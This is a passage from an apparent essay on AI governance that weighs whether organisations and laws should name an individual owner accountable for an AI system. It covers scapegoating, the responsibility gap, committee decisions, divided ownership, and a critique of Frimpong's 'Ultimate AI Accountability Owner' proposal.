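Some evidence also suggests that firms dislike being identifiable. CCIA asked the ministry to remove or substantially narrow the duty to publish risk measures, and to let companies withhold personal data, which could well include a supervisor's name. It cited security and competition. BSA wanted the local representative of a foreign AI company to be only a contact point, because liability might deter qualified bodies from taking the role. These responses show resistance to publicity and personal exposure, but any wish to escape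 blame is an inference. The ministry kept the requirement to name a supervisor despite the objections.

The evidence about officials is weaker still. During Robodebt, a department paid for a critical report and never collected it. This suggests that somebody didn't want it on file, but it doesn't show that officials write laws to keep themselves out of them.

The usual explanation for why voluntary standards don't require a named person is that a general text can't prescribe how an organisation arranges its staff. ISO/IEC 42001's stated scope supports this, but the US memorandum also covers agencies of very different sizes and still requires someone's signature.

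The remaining explanations are inferred from the wording of laws. Lawmakers are used to addressing organisations, which can pay and which outlast their managers. This habit probably matters, since the EU and China both fine companies. But it can't be the full explanation, because British regulators fined both TSB and Abarca, and the EU makes medical device manufacturers appoint a responsible person.

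The EU AI Act also treats oversight partly as a property of the system, because Article 14 governs how the vendor designs the tool. A regulator can test a stop button without asking whose job it is to press it. The decision to buy the tool isn't a software feature, so a law organised around such features can easily leave it out.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a more general difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they caused, what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top even if that person could not have known, and he rejected blaming the whole group because in practice that lets each member off.

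The problem of many hands explains very well why the Robodebt inquiries took so long, but it doesn't explain why frameworks name no one, because naming the responsible person in advance is one of the remedies for it. Britain adopted its senior managers regime partly for this reason.

### The objections to a single owner

An organisation that has to name someone may choose a person it is willing to lose. A company might have a compliance officer sign for a profitable system, then respond to a scandal by dismissing the officer, keeping the system and announcing that it has dealt with the problem. Naming the officer in advance makes this quicker. Investigators may also stop too early because they already have someone who was plainly responsible, and so never ask why the budget was too small.

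Scapegoating is a serious risk, but leaving the name out doesn't avoid it. Uber had no single person in charge of the combined risk, and only the driver was prosecuted. When nobody above the loop has a documented duty, the easiest person to blame is the one nearest to the harm. A rule can make scapegoating harder by requiring that the owner have the power to stop the system, and by letting owners record refused requests for money or staff. Investigators could then use that record to identify whoever refused.

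#### Blame without control

Naming someone as accountable also doesn't give that person any power. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes social workers who use predictive software. If they override it and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge".

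American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L. Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Htin points out that the formula fails if a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't. The burden of having the doctor verify the result is then practically infinite, so the doctor isn't negligent under the formula, although a court that reasons from hindsight might decide otherwise.

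The same objection applies to a hospital executive who owns the tool, since the executive can't inspect its workings either. Htin would therefore split the duties. The hospital must design a workable job for its staff and train them for the system's failures, the developer must show that the tool is robust, and both must monitor it and report failures. Suppose the developer would have to spend $2 million to show how uncertain each result is, while 500 hospitals would otherwise spend $50,000 each on extra checks, or $25 million in total. It then makes sense to give that duty to the developer.

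Htin's duties fall on companies, though, and following a framework such as NIST's would count as evidence of reasonable care. The hypothetical hospital had most of that paperwork and still couldn't switch off its triage tool. Someone at each company has to hold the duty. *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) argues for aligning control with accountability, because control enables people to get good results from AI and accountability motivates them to. For an executive, the relevant control is over whether to run the tool at all, and an executive who can't get good evidence about the tool can still refuse to use it.

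#### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a deeper version of this objection in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. A machine that learns as it operates changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Holding either of them responsible would be unfair, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

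Matthias claims that even a perfect investigation would find nobody with enough control to be held responsible. If this is right, a named owner is responsible in name only. The problem of many hands is different, because several people each had some control and an investigator could in principle work out their shares.

The strict answerability that Baum and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a good reply because it doesn't depend on fault or on predicting a particular result. The head of customer service at the online shop can't know which refund the agent will wrongly refuse tomorrow, but she can find out roughly how many it will, cap the amounts, and decide what error rate would make her turn it off. She makes those choices before the agent acts, and she can explain them.

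The reply supports requiring an explanation more strongly than it supports punishment. If the owner took every sensible precaution and the agent still did something nobody could have foreseen, she owes the customer an explanation but doesn't deserve a penalty. Some harm is accidental, and Matthias was right that it would be unfair to blame someone for it. But people need the owner's reasons to tell an accident from carelessness.

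#### Defensive delay

People who will personally answer for a system have a reason not to switch it on. Suppose a triage tool would spare 40 patients a year a dangerous wait but make five others wait too long. An inquiry could question the tool's owner about the five. If the hospital never buys the tool, the 40 will still wait, and probably nobody will ask why. A cautious executive will therefore keep commissioning reviews. BSA expressed a version of this worry when it warned that liability would deter qualified representatives.

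BSI suggests that settling who is in charge could instead speed up adoption. That may be true in a company where projects stall because nobody can approve them. But BSI sells certification in this field and gives no measurement to support the suggestion.

A better reply is that the delay depends on what the owner answers for. Under a standard of reasonable steps, like the one in British finance, the five bad outcomes are not in themselves a breach. The hospital could also require written reasons for rejecting or postponing a tool, so that the owner must account for the 40 as well. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, because an identifiable patient harmed by software will always attract more attention than one who could have been helped. For a tool that sorts the hospital's invoices, the delay would probably outweigh the protection, and a team's name on a list may be enough.

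#### Decisions that nobody made alone

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used votes like the following to argue that a group's judgment can't always be reduced to the judgments of its members. Suppose a committee of three will approve a hiring tool if it is both accurate and fair. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is accurate but unfair, and Chloe thinks it is fair but inaccurate. If they vote on each question separately, the tool passes both votes two to one and the committee approves it, even though two of the three members think the company shouldn't use it.

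Naming Ana as the person who decided would be false, and naming the chair might be no better. Committees also have advantages, since Ben and Chloe each saw a problem that Ana missed. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and Garcez, 2026) goes further and treats accountability as an ecosystem that includes infrastructure, supply chains and the people who use a language model.

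But one person can own a decision without having made it alone. The committee can approve the tool and give one person the job of explaining the approval, watching the results and suspending the tool between meetings. The hospital's triage tool ran for 20 days because nobody had that job. The minutes should also record how each member voted and why. In this example, they would show that most of the committee had opposed the tool, which the company should know before anyone uses it.

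#### Who can pay

Victims usually need money more than they need the name of the person responsible, and individuals don't have enough to compensate them. The two Robodebt settlements came to A$587 million. Divided among the 12 officials who had breached the code of conduct, that would be almost A$49 million each. A company might also use the named person as a defence, arguing that it appointed someone competent and that the failure was theirs.

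That is a decisive argument against replacing the organisation's liability with an individual's, but not against having both. The organisation should pay whether or not its owner was at fault, and the law should state this to rule out the defence. The owner's job is to explain and to change the system. Robodebt's recipients got compensation years before anyone established who had misled Cabinet, which suggests that compensating people and holding someone accountable are separate problems.

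### Several owners with separate duties

Most of these objections weaken if an organisation divides ownership and records who is responsible for each part. The retailer with the hiring tool could make its head of recruitment responsible for the tool's goal and the cut-off of 60. Its head of data would test the tool and report each month on whom it rejects. The vendor would name someone who must disclose known faults and warn customers before an update. The retailer's chief operating officer would settle disagreements and decide whether to keep the tool.

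Responsibility has to be divided by decision, with one person named for each decision above the loop, even though the system as a whole has several. If the document says that all four are "jointly responsible for AI", a rejected applicant still can't identify one person who answers for the decision. Any of the three people at the retailer should be able to suspend the tool, but restarting it should require the operating officer's written approval, so that the tool stays off if they disagree.

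After TSB's failure, the regulator could rely on a written division of responsibilities like this. But harm can also come from gaps between those responsibilities, as it did at Uber, so somebody needs a duty to review the combined effect of everyone's decisions and take on any decision the document omits. This partly restores the single owner, but limits the role to a job one person can do.

Thompson later argued along similar lines that people should be held responsible for an organisation's design as well as for single decisions. On that view, whoever drew up the retailer's list would answer for its gaps.

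### Frimpong's Ultimate AI Accountability Owner

Victor Frimpong's *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* (2025) proposes one of the more detailed schemes for a named owner. Its "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" is the person or post that must ultimately answer for what an AI system does. The owner need not build or run the system, but has formal authority to approve and oversee it. Frimpong would require organisations to choose an owner before deployment, and wants lawmakers to make this mandatory for high-risk uses.

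The paper applies the idea to three past failures. For Amazon's recruiting tool, which penalised applications containing the word "women", the owner would be the head of human resources. For automated share trading, it would be the chief investment officer. For IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave unsafe advice on cancer treatment, it would be the hospital's chief medical officer, working with a counterpart at IBM.

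When a vendor is involved, the vendor and client sign an agreement. They compile a dossier on the training data, test results and known limits, and one "primary" owner gives final approval. If a flaw in the model causes harm, the vendor's owner commissions an outside audit. If the harm comes from a mistake in how the client used the model, the client's owner investigates. If both contributed, the primary owner calls a joint meeting.

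The scheme does well on naming the owner beforehand, since the system can't go live without one. But the introduction allows the owner to be an "individual or entity", so a company could name itself.

The results are uneven on the power to change or stop the system. The chief investment officer could shut down any trading algorithm, which is the right power to have, but is also responsible for the portfolio's performance, a conflict similar to that of Uber's safety manager. The chief medical officer would have to approve every treatment recommendation the AI made. If a hospital's system made 200 a day and each took five minutes to approve, this would take almost 17 hours a day. The owner would become another reviewer in the loop, with no time to consider whether the hospital should be using the system.

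The dossier and a shared risk register would give the owner good information before launch. After launch, the scheme depends on knowing whether a harm came from the model or from its use, and the two companies will often dispute this. If the vendor blames the hospital's data and the hospital blames the model, each owner has a reason to wait for the other. It would be safer for the client's owner to suspend the system before the companies settle the cause.

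The owner would report to a board committee, and regulators would have someone to contact, so a forum could question the owner. But Frimpong leaves the consequences open, asking regulators to define the owner's liability and to protect organisations that act in good faith. Frimpong also acknowledges that the risk of being sued could deter good candidates, that a junior technician with the title would be useless, and that a multinational might not know in which country to place the role.

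Two of the paper's claims about existing rules are wrong. It says the EU AI Act appoints a "Responsible Person", but the Act has no such role for the people who develop or deploy AI, and the source cited dates from 2021, three years before the final Act. The paper also says no established framework identifies who is ultimately responsible for AI's outcomes. But British banks had been giving senior managers responsibility for whole areas of business since 2016, and Canada's directive had made a senior official responsible for automated decisions since 2019. Frimpong's proposal is closer to an extension of these rules than to a new idea.

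Nobody has yet tested whether naming an owner works. Frimpong relied on public documents about past failures, which can show where an owner was missing but not what one would have done. The paper proposes a survey of executives at about a hundred firms about what liability they would accept, and a year-long study inside a hospital. Researchers would follow how staff handled AI errors for four months, watch the chief medical officer take on the role, and compare response times in the last four months with the earlier ones. A faster response would be encouraging, but new training and a year of being observed could also explain it, so the study would need a second hospital without an owner for comparison.
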